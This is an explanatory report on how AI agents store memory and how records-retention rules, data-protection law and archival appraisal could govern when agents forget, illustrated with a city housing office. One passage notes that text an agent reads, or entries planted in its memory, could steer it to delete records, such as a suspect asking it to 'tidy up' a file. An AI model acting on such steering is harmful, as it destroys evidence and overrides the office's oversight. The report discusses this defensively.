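# Forgetting policies for AI agents based on records retention rules

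## What does an AI agent store, and what does a retention rule govern?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. The UNC School of Government's *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* describes local government agents that could monitor an inbox and route the messages, schedule appointments or update a database. Many agents keep information about people and tasks from one session to the next. A forgetting policy is a set of rules for what information an agent may keep and when the agent must delete it.

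*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it. Archives, public offices and hospitals had to decide what to keep and what to discard long before software agents existed, and they have written rules for doing so. Only some of those rules translate well into agent software.

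### How an agent remembers

A model almost never learns from its conversations, despite what the word "memory" suggests, as Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026), a guide from the law firm ZwillGen. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same however much a user tells it. The application around the model sends the relevant history, or a summary of it, with each new message, so remembering amounts to "the model being handed its notes again and again". The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) also says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that a language model has no memory of its own and that developers add one as a separate component. Commercial services now often sell the model and the memory together, which probably explains some of the confusion.

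Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes how one model, Claude, uses a memory directory. Before starting a task, Claude requests a listing of the directory. The application returns the file names, Claude requests the file that looks relevant, and the application adds its text to the prompt. During the task, Claude can also request that the application create, edit or delete files, and a later session starts from the same directory. Claude only issues requests, which the application carries out on storage that the deploying organisation controls.

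Every write to an external store and every read from it passes through ordinary code, where an organisation can put a retention rule. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, describes external stores as open to inspection and updating, and memory inside the model's weights as harder to inspect or edit.

Source memory is an item that came from elsewhere, such as a user's message, a document or the result of a tool call. Derived memory is an item the agent wrote from other items. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that, after hundreds of return requests, might write itself a general rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days can have an express replacement. The requests are source memory and the rule is derived memory. The survey describes the usual ways of deriving memory, hand-written developer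 rules and periodic summaries by a model, as fragile and hard to validate.

### One message and its copies

Suppose a city housing office runs an agent that answers applicants' questions and prepares their benefit files. An applicant types, "I moved in with my sister in March." Household size and rent both affect the benefit, so the agent has good reason to act on this sentence. By the next morning, the sentence could be stored in most of these places.

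| Place | What it might hold | Source or derived |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The message, beside the office's instructions and earlier notes | Source, with derived notes |
| Session history | The whole exchange, including the agent's replies | Both |
| Extracted fact or profile | "Lives with sister since March" | Derived |
| Summary | "Household change reported, sister's income still missing" | Derived |
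| Embedding | A list of numbers computed from the message | Derived |
| Benefit file | A household form that names the sister | Derived |
| Tool and audit logs | The call that updated the file, and often the full prompt | Both |
| Backup | Last night's copy of the stores above | Both |
| Model weights | Nothing, unless someone trains a model on the chats | Outside agent memory |

The context window is the text a model can process in one call. Its contents vanish when the call ends, and according to Ding and colleagues, only what the agent saved persists. So the first copy of the sister message disappears without a rule to delete it.

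The simplest thing an agent stores is its session history. Tzolov's *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 6)* (2026) describes how Spring AI, a toolkit for building agents in Java, stores the full conversation and can preserve it across restarts. When the window fills, the oldest messages drop out. For long-term memory in the same toolkit, the agent selects particular facts and writes them to files. Spring AI Community's *AutoMemoryTools* describes these as facts "worth keeping forever". A change of address doesn't meet that description, since a housing office may find it out of date within months.

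Selection also introduces mistakes. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake, and the system then concludes that the user is no longer allergic. The housing agent could just as easily write "household of two" when the sister has three children, or store "March" without the year. A note in the profile shapes later answers, and the applicant may never see it.

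When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the application can replace the older part with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction. Tzolov warns that this kind of compression loses precise facts. Those facts often matter in a benefit claim, where the month of the move may affect when the office starts paying a different amount.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a separate model computes from a piece of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. To search its memory, the agent's software computes an embedding *u* of the question and compares it with each stored embedding *v*, usually by cosine similarity, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The question "who shares the applicant's home?" can therefore bring up the sister message, even though they have no words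 in common. Most such stores also keep the original text, so the search index often contains another copy of the sentence.

For retention purposes, an agent's memory is any information it keeps outside its weights and can bring back into later work. This includes the benefit file, which belongs to the office's case system. A developer might not think of the file as memory, but the agent can open it next month and bring information about the sister back into its prompt.

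AEPD treats logs as a second kind of memory, alongside the memory an agent uses to do its job. Logs record what each component did, so that people can investigate faults and attacks. If one outside model serves the city's housing, parking and tax agents, the provider's logs can hold prompts from all three, and someone could use them to assemble a profile of a resident. Memory files can also have a history. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log of every change, a way to restore an earlier version, and a way to redact content from the history. If an office corrects "lives with sister" to "lives alone", the history may still contain the first version.

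Backups are copies of the stores as they stood on the day they were made, and they let the office restore its systems after a failure. The weights change only if someone uses the chats or logs as training data, and removing information from the weights afterwards is a separate research problem.

After a few hundred cases, the agent might also write itself a working rule that applicants who move in with relatives often leave out the relative's income. This rule does not fit neatly in the table, because it contains no names but was drawn from the sister message and many others.

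### Records, personal data and the people who answer for them

Archival practice, or records management, is the handling of an organisation's records from creation through use to destruction or transfer to an archive. The Federal Records Act requires it of US federal agencies, and state laws require it of state and local agencies. Private companies usually write their own retention schedules, because tax, employment and other laws require them to keep certain records.

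A record is information that someone keeps as evidence of an activity or decision, whatever its format. It is debatable how much of an agent's memory fits this definition. In the memo *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 21, 2026), the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) told federal agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Whether material is a record depends on whether the agency relies on it, circulates it or builds it into its systems. In one of the memo's scenarios, an employee asks an AI system some early research questions and never uses the answers, so this material is probably not a record. In another, a security department captures the log of an employee's AI use for an investigation, and the log becomes a record.

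Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) applies a broader test to state and local agencies, under which an input and output that relate to public business are a public record. The sister message is a record under both tests, since the housing agent acts on it and files it. The tests could give different results for an applicant who asks what documents to bring and never applies. A city office answers to state law, so it may not be able to use the less demanding federal test.

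The same sentence can also fall under more than one rule. Retention depends on a record's content and function, not its format, according to Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024). The Texas State Library and Archives Commission gives the example of a chatbot on a city website, whose exchanges it classifies as general correspondence, as it would a human clerk's. In the housing office, the chat transcript might be correspondence while the household form belongs to a benefit case, which has a different retention period.

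NARA's *Records Basics* exempts copies that staff keep only for convenience, provided they hold no unique information and nobody uses them in taking action. This exemption is doubtful for embeddings, because the agent uses them to find the facts it then acts on.

eCFR's *What definitions apply to the regulations in Subchapter B?* gives the federal definition of a retention period, which is the length of time that an agency must keep a record. This period is a minimum. Disposition is what happens to the record afterwards. It may be destruction, transfer to an archive or a review, so a record is not always deleted when its retention period ends.

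The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on handling personal data. Under Article 3, it applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It covers a housing office in Lyon, for example, but ordinarily not one in Ohio that serves local residents.

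Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and a person who can be identified indirectly counts as identifiable. The message is therefore personal data about both the applicant and the sister, because the office can easily work out who the sister is. She has never dealt with the agent and may not know that it exists. The definition looks stable for now, since EU member states agreed in October 2026 to defend it in negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the bloc's digital laws (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

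The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and by what means to process personal data. AEPD treats an agent as one of those means, so the housing office remains the controller and is accountable for what the agent keeps. A company that hosts the model for the office is normally a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, protects health information. It binds health plans, clearinghouses that process health claims, and providers that conduct certain transactions electronically, such as billing, according to *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It also binds their business associates, the outside firms that handle health information for them (*Who must follow HIPAA*). HHS adds that it cannot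 use the rule to regulate other kinds of public agency. If the applicant's clinic sends the housing office a letter about a disability, HIPAA binds the clinic but in most cases not the office.

### Writing, reading back and deleting

"How long may the agent remember?" runs together three questions that a rule can answer separately.

The first is what the agent may write. The move is relevant to the benefit, but a remark in the same chat about the sister's divorce probably is not. AEPD asks for a clear policy on what goes into memory for each kind of processing. The natural place to apply that policy is the code that executes the write. Anthropic suggests a check there that strips sensitive data before a file is stored, as a stronger guarantee than the model's tendency to refuse to write such data.

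What the agent may read back for a given task depends partly on how the store is laid out. AEPD describes two extremes. An organisation can put everything in one repository and leave the agent to control which data it uses, or it can divide memory by type of processing, then by case, then by user. If memory is divided, the city's parking agent cannot read the fact about the sister, even though the city still holds it. With a single repository, only the agent's judgement keeps that fact out of a conversation about parking permits.

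Finally, a retention rule sets when the item must be removed and the day the retention period starts, such as the day of the message or the day the benefit case closes.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. During an appeal, the office may have to preserve the household form while barring the agent from using it for anything else. A fact that the agent can no longer retrieve may still be on disk, and hiding it from search does not meet a duty to erase it. The legal traditions also emphasize different questions. HIPAA's minimum necessary rule limits how much information people use, disclose or request, which for an agent mostly concerns reading back. The GDPR's purpose limitation applies to writing and reading, and its storage limitation applies to deletion. A retention schedule sets an end date. The office may not destroy the file before then, and it needs a reason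 to keep the file afterwards.

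## How do agent memory systems forget today?

Agent software that forgets usually does so to save space or to stop old notes from crowding out better ones in memory searches. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), the common methods are decay with age and thresholds on importance, both of which target information that is no longer useful. Some systems never forget. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) describes one, MemPalace, that keeps everything word for word and has no delete function.

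### Age limits, count limits and disuse

The simplest method is a fixed expiry time. The software records a date for each item, and a scheduled job deletes items older than the limit. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine that can also store an agent's memories, added such a job in version 3.8. The documentation page *Agentic memory retention* gives an example policy that keeps up to 5,000 sessions for 90 days and up to 2,000 long-term memories with no age limit.

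OpenSearch counts the ninety days from the last update, and each new entry in a session restarts the count, so older messages can be kept much longer. If a housing applicant returned to the same session once a month, the March message about her sister would stay in memory as long as she kept writing.

Items can also be kept for a much shorter time. When a store exceeds its count limit, the job deletes the oldest items until it is back under the limit, even if those items are only days old. An office that had to keep every session for at least 90 days would need to leave the count limit off. It could also pin individual sessions, which exempts them from both limits.

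OpenSearch labels its retention feature experimental, advises against using it in production and leaves it off by default, so memories accumulate indefinitely unless someone turns it on. The clean-up job then runs every 24 hours, and searches can still return an expired memory until the next run. The job never runs on installations that keep several customers' data separate, even if they have retention policies. Deleting a session by hand leaves its individual entries in place until a later clean-up, which never happens in a store with no retention policy.

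A system that limits the number of stored items also needs a rule for which item to delete first. It can delete the oldest item or the one the agent has gone longest without using. Suppose the housing agent noted an applicant's preferred language in the first session and has read the note in every session since. Deleting by age would remove the note early, while deleting by last use would keep it.

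Age and size only roughly indicate a memory's value. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) gives the example of a note about lunch preferences that expires on the same schedule as a project deadline.

### Decay curves

A decay curve lowers an item's score gradually instead of cutting it off on a set day. The usual formula is

*R*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*),

where *t* is the time since the agent last used the item and λ sets how fast the score falls from 1 towards 0. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, a memory system built at China Mobile, chose λ = 0.05 for lasting business knowledge and λ = 0.2 for passing context. If *t* counts days, then after ten unused days an item of the lasting kind scores exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and an item of passing context scores exp(−2) ≈ 0.14.

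The curve deletes nothing until someone adds a threshold. *MemArchitect* (2026), which borrows a more elaborate curve from spaced-repetition software, prunes memories that fall below 0.3. Under the simple formula, a memory reaches that level after ln(1/0.3)/λ days, or about 24 days at λ = 0.05 and 6 days at λ = 0.2. Every use resets *t* to zero, so at λ = 0.05 a fact that the agent reads every three weeks would never be pruned.

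The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his work on human forgetting in 1885. *Retention You Can Predict, Scope and Delete* (2026) lists earlier systems including MemoryBank (2024), which applied an Ebbinghaus curve to a language model's memory, and Generative Agents (2023), which used a decay factor of 0.995 when ranking memories. The decay in Generative Agents affected only which memories came up in a search, and the store kept growing.

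*Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) proposes that company agents hide memories without deleting them. Memories that look out of date become dormant, so ordinary searches skip them, but the system can bring them back. Retiring a memory requires a check against policy, and the agent cannot restore a retired memory on its own.

### Importance scores

An importance score combines several signals, and the system deletes the lowest-scoring items when it runs out of room. Gu and colleagues use this formula:

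score = 0.4 × content quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × recency and use + 0.1 × security risk.

Content quality and business value scores range from 0 to 3. The security risk score is −2 for sensitive data, such as addresses and phone numbers, and −10 for dangerous content, such as hate speech.

FSFM was tested on two samples of customer interactions from China Mobile's service assistant, one with 443,902 records from Guangdong province and the other with 433,686 from all 31 provinces. Each sample also included 1,000 dangerous records from a public dataset. FSFM could keep only 70% of the records, while a comparison system kept them all.

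FSFM removed all of the dangerous content. In the national sample it kept 52.8% of the sensitive records, or roughly 109,000 records if the rate holds for the whole sample. It also deleted 28.8% of the records the researchers had classed as important but only 0.2% of the generic, low-quality ones, which contradicts Gu and colleagues' description of aggressive pruning of low-value content. The paper's speed results are also inconsistent, with an 8.49% gain in access efficiency in the abstract but queries running about 30% faster in the tables.

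The weights may explain why so many sensitive records survived. Before counting recency, a sensitive record with top marks for quality and business value scores 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.9. A harmless but generic record with one point on each scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the system discards it first. The weights do not explain why the system discarded important records and kept generic ones.

Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, builds a similar penalty into a memory design called MaRS. Each memory carries a type, a creation time, a note of its source, a cost *w* in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and a sensitivity score *s* between 0 and 1. Software sets *s* by looking for contact details, names and topics such as health or finance, and the user can raise or lower it. The system then computes

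score = (*U* − λₚ*s*) / *w*,

where *U* estimates usefulness and λₚ sets the weight of privacy. MaRS can also apply time limits to each type of memory. The scoring itself, however, only leads to deletions when the store exceeds its budget of tokens, so a very sensitive note in a half-empty store can remain.

Alqithami compared six methods of choosing what to delete. Five of them delete the oldest items, the least recently used items, the items with the lowest priority after decay, groups of related events that a summary can replace, or random items. The sixth is a hybrid of several methods. The benchmark, FiFA, simulates 15 agents in situations such as a social gathering, a shared project and a crisis. Each method was run with five memory budgets, from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, and ten random seeds, for a total of 300 runs. The overall score gives 25% each to coherence and completed goals,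 20% to accuracy about people, and 15% each to privacy and cost. The results table has no row for the summary method.

| Method | Overall | Coherence | Goals completed | Privacy | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.635 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.722 | 0.935 |
| Oldest first | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.061 | 0.752 | 0.941 |
| Priority with decay | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Least recently used | 0.590 | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.780 | 0.887 |
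| Hybrid | 0.589 | 0.590 | 0.069 | 0.768 | 0.730 |

Random deletion ranked first. The paper's abstract reports that the hybrid won with a score of about 0.911, but applying the benchmark's own weights to the hybrid's separate scores gives 0.589. Random deletion benefited from needing few resources to run. It also had a perfect score for accuracy about people, but that measure counts only the references an agent makes, so an agent that rarely mentions anyone scores well.

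The privacy column matters most for a forgetting policy, but its differences are not statistically significant (*p* = 0.485). Alqithami attributes this partly to the test's hostile prompts, which cause many of the violations regardless of what the memory contains. The agents also completed fewer than 8% of their goals, so the benchmark is a weak guide to agents doing real work.

### Overwriting on conflict

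When a user says "I live in Boston" in January and "I moved to Austin" in February, a system can replace the first fact with the second. In the memory system Mem0, a model compares each new fact with the stored ones and decides whether to add, update or delete a fact, or do nothing. Yang points out that Mem0's delete operation responds to contradictions, not to a user's request to forget.

Overwriting depends on correctly judging which fact is out of date. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured what happens when that judgement is wrong. The test set has 530 questions about invented people, each with about ten stored memories. A first step labels every memory as current, superseded, expired and so on, and a filter then keeps the outdated ones out of the answering model's prompt. Those memories stay in the store, but deleting them would have the same effect on the answer.

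With perfect labels, the filter raised accuracy from 56–60% to 76–82% across three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Claude Sonnet model). Vinayaka then corrupted the labels on a subset of 204 questions. When nearly half the labels were wrong, the filter made answers about 18 percentage points less accurate than giving the model every memory.

With 20% of labels corrupted, the filter's benefit to Claude Haiku was still 18 points when the errors kept stale facts, but only about 5 points when they removed current ones. Keeping every memory and labelling each one was also unsafe, because wrong labels misled the model. Vinayaka recommends deleting memories only after measuring these errors on similar data, and otherwise keeping everything unlabelled.

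Most of the evidence is synthetic, and a follow-up on 100 questions from a public benchmark found a 3-point improvement that could be due to chance. Still, the housing office example shows the risk. If the applicant moves out in June and the agent replaces "lives with sister" with "lives alone", it loses the fact it needs to calculate the applicant's benefit for March to June.

The study measures only the accuracy of answers. Keeping a fact by mistake does little to reduce accuracy, but it may harm the person the fact describes.

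### Usefulness and entitlement

The methods above mostly estimate how much a memory will help the agent. A retention rule depends on whether the organisation still has a right or a duty to hold the information. The organisation may therefore have to delete a memory that is still very useful to the agent, or keep one that is useless to it.

Suppose the housing agent has the sister's phone number and looks it up every week, because she answers questions faster than the applicant does. Then the applicant moves out, and the sister, who no longer has anything to do with the claim, asks the office to delete her number. The office must delete it unless it has another ground for keeping it. But the number is among the agent's most used memories, so a decay curve, an importance score and a least-recently-used rule would all tend to keep it.

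Suppose the office rejects a claim, the applicant does not respond, and nobody opens the file for a year. At λ = 0.05, the file's score is exp(−18.25), about one hundred-millionth, and any system that deletes records for disuse would have removed it long before then. But the office's retention schedule may require it to keep rejected claims for five years, because an auditor or a court may need the file in the fourth year.

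A sensitivity penalty does not solve either problem. In both FSFM and MaRS, a memory's usefulness can outweigh the penalty, and nothing in the score marks a record that the office has a duty to keep. Sensitivity is also a poor guide to whether the office is entitled to keep a record. A rejected claim may contain a highly sensitive medical letter, and the office may still have to keep it.

A usefulness score counts any use of a fact, whereas the test in data protection law is whether the office still needs the fact for the purpose for which it holds it. The two overlap somewhat, because long disuse is some evidence that the office no longer needs the fact. But if the city's parking agent keeps consulting the sister's address, the score goes up even though the office has no better reason to hold the address than before.

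Much of what an agent stores, such as a note that one web form loads slowly, isn't covered by any rule that requires the office to keep or delete it. Usefulness scores like a decay curve are a reasonable way to clear out these notes.

### Who should carry out the deletion?

Leaving deletion to a model is attractive because it can interpret a request such as "forget my sister's details". Yang measured how much this helps, using 385 difficult cases and 13 configurations of memory software. Software with fixed rules succeeded in at most 5% of the cases where an identifier appeared in a different form, such as with different spacing or capitals. Calling a model when the memory was first written solved those cases, but did not help the system distinguish addresses with the same beginning, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x.

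Calling a model at the moment of deletion worked best. Excluding one category that tests editing more than forgetting, it raised the success rate from about 70% to 93–94%. Each change took about 2.3 seconds, compared with less than 0.2 seconds with fixed rules.

Several features of the test make these figures somewhat less reliable. One of the tested systems is Yang's own, and the model that carried out the deletions had also drafted many of the cases. On 77 cases from outside contributors, the gain was 12 to 18 points, compared with 28 to 30 on the original set. The test also counts a case as a success if the unwanted text is missing from the top ten search results, even though the text may still be on disk.

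Even so, the results make a good case for using a model to find the right items. But the model is badly placed to decide whether the office may delete them, because the retention schedule and the pending appeal may not appear in the conversation. Text that the agent reads can also steer it. An applicant under investigation could ask it to tidy up the file, and Gu and colleagues warn of attacks that plant such text in memory. Instructions in a prompt are weak protection because, as Ding and colleagues observe, agents built on language models don't enforce boundaries between kinds of memory at runtime.

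MaRS lets users set time limits for each type of memory and bar named people from long-term storage. Users know best what they want an agent to forget, but the applicant has no authority to erase the office's record of its own decision, and the sister can't set these rules because she isn't a user of the system.

The remaining option is a separate policy layer, code between the agent and its memory that checks every write, read and deletion. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing agent memory, includes such a layer for writes and reads. Under the policy "Do not retain the user's health information", the layer drops an entry about a medication schedule before the memory system stores it. A second kind of policy withholds stored entries from the agent without deleting them. Because the layer is separate, an organisation can apply one policy to several memory products.

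A system with a separate policy layer can still leave the decision to a model. In the *HEAMS* experiments, a language model interprets the written policies and accepts or rejects each entry whole, so rejecting an entry because it mentions medication also discards any appointment time in it. A separate layer can also contain the wrong kind of rule. *MemArchitect* puts its policies in a separate layer, but its pruning rule still depends on how likely an entry is to be recalled.

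Splitting the work between ordinary code and the model is more defensible. The code stores the dates and the duties to keep records, and only the code can authorise a deletion. The model searches for notes about the sister and proposes a list to delete. If the model mistakenly lists a rejected claim, the code blocks the deletion because the five-year retention period has not ended.

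## What can an agent take from archival retention schedules?

Ordinary code can block an early deletion only if someone gives it the dates. In a public office, the dates come from a retention schedule, which lists the kinds of record the office holds and gives each kind a retention period, a trigger (the event that starts the period) and a disposition. US federal agencies may not destroy a record without an approved schedule and must treat unscheduled records as permanent, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025). Agent software with a size limit instead deletes the oldest items, even if nobody has classified them.

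### Grouping records by function

A schedule covers groups of records, not single documents. The usual group is the record series, a set of records that an office keeps together because they come from the same activity, concern the same function or document the same kind of transaction. An agency identifies its series by analysing what it does and then taking an inventory. The National Archives advises whoever runs the inventory to ask staff about their work instead of their records, because staff may not realise that the information they use is a record.

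This is good advice for agents too. A developer would probably list the housing agent's stores as a session table, a database of embeddings and a log, but its functions include answering general questions, gathering evidence for claims and drafting letters. The records of one function are usually in several stores. For example, the sister's move is in the session history, the profile and the benefit file, and a schedule entry for benefit claims covers all three. A setting such as "embeddings, 90 days" would apply the same retention period to a disputed claim and a question about opening hours.

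### Deciding what is worth keeping

Archivists use the term "appraisal" for judging a record's value. Schellenberg (1956), an archivist at the US National Archives, distinguished two kinds of value. Primary value is a record's value to the agency that made it, and secondary value is its value to other people once the agency has finished with it. A record can have secondary value as evidence of how the agency worked or as a source of information about the people and conditions the agency dealt with.

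The sister message has primary value while the office calculates the benefit or may have to defend its decision. On its own it has almost no secondary value, although thousands of such messages might interest a historian of housing. The agent's working rule about relatives' income does have secondary value, because it is evidence of how the office handled claims.

The National Archives divides an agency's own need for records into administrative, fiscal and legal value. Legal value depends on things like the right to appeal, the time limit for lawsuits and whether the same information exists elsewhere. The importance scores in agent software mostly estimate administrative value.

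Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist whose manual first appeared in 1922, objected to archivists choosing which records to keep. *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness* (Hohmann, 2016) reconstructs his argument from two properties of records. Records are impartial in the sense that people made them to get something done, not to inform posterity. They are also interrelated, since one transaction is spread over many documents, and each helps a reader understand the others. An archivist who keeps some and discards others breaks those links and introduces a purpose the records did not have.

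Schellenberg replied mainly that no government can afford to keep everything, and that scholars couldn't find their way through the records if one did. W. Kaye Lamb, a Canadian archivist, agreed with Jenkinson that most selection should happen before records reach the archive, but doubted that administrators should decide alone, because they take a shorter view of history. Hohmann concludes that Jenkinson's account was more incomplete than wrong, and that selection always loses something.

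Jenkinson's objection is fairly strong for agents, because they write notes specifically for later use. A tool log comes close to the kind of record he valued, since software writes it as each action happens. A model writes a case summary for a later session and leaves out whatever seemed unimportant. An office that deletes the chat and the log but keeps the summary has kept the least impartial of the three. If someone may dispute a decision, the office should therefore keep the chat and the log at least as long as the summary.

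### Setting the period, the trigger and the authority

Some retention rules depend only on a record's age, as in "destroy when 3 years old". Others depend on an event, such as the closing of a case or the arrival of a newer version. Suppose an applicant files a claim in January 2024, the case closes in December 2029, and the retention period is five years. A rule based on age would destroy the application in January 2029, while the case is still open. A rule based on the closing date would keep it until December 2034. Expiry times in agent software usually count from when the agent wrote or last used a memory, so they too can delete a memory while the matter it concerns is still open.

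The National Archives publishes its General Records Schedules, which cover records common to many agencies, as a file that software can read. The file splits each instruction into three or four fields, including the number of years and whether they run from the record's creation or from an event. In its guide to such instructions, the National Archives shows how to encode a transfer 15 years after a case closes, and notes that a system may not have captured the closing date.

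That is likely to be a common problem for agents. The closing date is in the case system, and the memory store needs to receive it. If the agent saved "lives with sister" without a case number, the software can't match the note to the closing date, so the five-year retention period never starts.

Some retention instructions are too vague for software. One example from the National Archives lets the reader choose, as appropriate, between a three-year limit and destruction once a record is obsolete. The National Archives also advises agencies to limit their use of "destroy when no longer needed", because it leaves the decision to individual users, and some records are destroyed too early while others are kept needlessly. An agent with that instruction would have to estimate its own need for each memory, so it would again depend on a usefulness score.

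A draft schedule then goes through clearance inside the agency, sometimes through the Government Accountability Office, and finally to the National Archives, which makes the final decision. The people who want to dispose of the files therefore can't authorise the disposal themselves. An agent's schedule needs the same separation. The agent may suggest a new category, but a person responsible for the records should approve it before the code applies it.

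### Fewer and broader classes

A detailed schedule may have a separate entry for each series. The National Archives' *Flexible Scheduling FAQ* (2010) describes "big bucket" schedules, in which each entry covers several related series. Under the current rules, everything in a bucket must have the same disposition and belong to the same work process, and a flexible bucket also covers future records that fit its description. If the housing agent starts saving voice transcripts next year, a bucket for benefit claims would already cover those that concern a claim. However, the whole bucket has to follow one retention period, usually the longest that any of its contents needs.

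Capstone, which the National Archives introduced for email in 2013, classifies messages by the account holder's role, so nobody has to read each one. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 6.1* (2023) makes senior officials' email permanent, keeps most other staff's email for seven years, and keeps support staff's for three. Agencies remove spam and personal messages from the permanent accounts before transferring the rest.

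Even this simple test has been hard to apply consistently. The National Archives' *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026), a draft revision not yet approved in June 2026, reports that agencies now have more than 19,500 positions whose email is kept permanently. Reviewers found that agencies had chosen these positions inconsistently because the categories were unclear. The draft would exclude purely administrative assistants and some posts whose email mostly appears in a superior's account. The National Archives expects the revision to reduce the number of permanent positions by about 10%.

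An agent could inherit a retention class from its role in the same way. The housing agent's work resembles customer service, which Capstone puts in the three-year group. But an agent might draft a policy for the director in the morning and answer a tenant in the afternoon, so its class would have to depend on whom it is working for in each session. Capstone offers a precedent, since a senior official's mailbox stays permanent even when an assistant manages it.

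An account holder's role is a poor guide to how much a message matters to the person it concerns. Three years may be too short to keep a chat about a disputed benefit, even if the account belongs to a junior employee. Capstone also excludes chat functions built into larger systems, so a federal agency could set retention by role for those chats but would need other authority to delete them.

The German guideline *Leitlinie zur Entwicklung eines Löschkonzepts mit Ableitung von Löschfristen für personenbezogene Daten* (Hammer and Schuler, 2022) describes how to plan the deletion of personal data. It proposes a small set of standard periods and three possible triggers: the collection of the data, the end of a process, and the end of the relationship with the person. Each combination of period and trigger is a deletion class. The guideline developed into the German standard DIN 66398 and then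 into the international standard ISO/IEC 27555, which has largely the same content as DIN 66398. The current German edition of the ISO standard dates from September 2025, according to Cortina Consult (2026).

The worked example comes from Toll Collect, which runs Germany's truck toll. It has seven standard periods: immediate deletion, 42 days, 120 days, and one, four, seven and twelve years. Combining these periods with three triggers would allow 21 classes, but an organisation can leave out those it doesn't need. The four-year period comes from a three-year limit on legal claims that starts only at the end of the calendar year.

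Each kind of data goes into the shortest standard period that covers the time the organisation needs it. Hammer and Schuler add that keeping data for twice the necessary time would rarely be justifiable. With Toll Collect's periods, data needed for 90 days would go into the 120-day class, which is 1.3 times as long. Data needed for 50 days would also go there, but 120 days is 2.4 times as long, so the organisation should add a class or finish the work within 42 days.

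If an organisation condenses one dataset into another, the guideline also allows it to put the result in a different class with a longer retention period, provided the result serves another purpose or is less sensitive. The agent's general rule about relatives' income might qualify. The profile entry "lives with sister since March" would not, because it identifies the same people for the same purpose as the original message.

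Deletion classes and archival schedules look alike, but an archival period is the minimum time to keep a record, while a deletion class sets the longest time that an office should normally keep personal data. Software therefore needs to store whether each date is a minimum or a maximum.

### The federal memo on AI materials

NARA's August 2026 memo applies the federal schedules to AI. NARA lists five common uses: asking research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising documents. In each one, a person gives an instruction and receives text. The list does not include agents that keep their own notes and act between instructions, so applying the memo to them is an inference.

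Information is a federal record only if it has value as evidence or for its content, and the agency preserves it or has reason to. NARA lists six circumstances that help decide whether information qualifies. The table applies them to two notes that a federal version of the housing agent might write.

| Circumstance | "Lives with sister since March" | "The rent form loads slowly" |
|---|---|---|
| The agency used it in official business | Yes | Yes, when the agent opens the form |
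| The agency relied on it in a decision | Yes | No |
| Someone circulated it | Yes, if staff see the profile | No |
| The agency built it into its systems | Yes, in the benefit file | Only if the agency runs the memory store |
| The agency controls it | Yes | Depends on the contract with the host |
| A legal or business duty requires it | Yes | No |

The note about the sister is clearly a record. The note about the form is harder to classify because NARA doesn't say how much weight to give each circumstance, but the classification matters little, since an agency could delete the note quickly either way.

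The memo also exempts rough notes that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder. The exemption probably doesn't cover an agent's notes that affect a claim, even if they look similar, because the agency relies on those notes whenever the agent acts on them, and other staff or agents may be able to read them. The status of notes stored by a vendor is less certain, because NARA does not necessarily count AI output on an outside platform as "received" until the agency captures it and uses it for official purposes.

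Two categories in the memo are useful for short-lived memories. A transitory record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and may destroy when that need ends. An intermediary record helps create another record, and the agency may destroy it once the other record exists. Both categories are based on the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which is stricter than the memo's short definitions. It excludes from both categories any record needed as evidence of a decision. An intermediary record must also have no purpose except creating the next record, and the agency must keep it until any remaining business need has ended.

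The schedule also lets an agency set a fixed retention period for transitory records, which avoids the vague instruction "when no longer needed". The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives to-do lists and one-off database queries as possible transitory records, and rough calculations and unimportant drafts as intermediary ones. An agent's scratch notes closely resemble these examples.

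A chat is less likely to qualify. An agency may destroy the recording of a meeting once it has fully transcribed it, but the National Archives does not extend this permission to interviews or other occasions for questioning people. An agent that asks who lives in the applicant's home is arguably conducting an interview. The chat is also evidence of what the applicant declared. An application that replaces old messages with a summary should therefore save the originals somewhere else.

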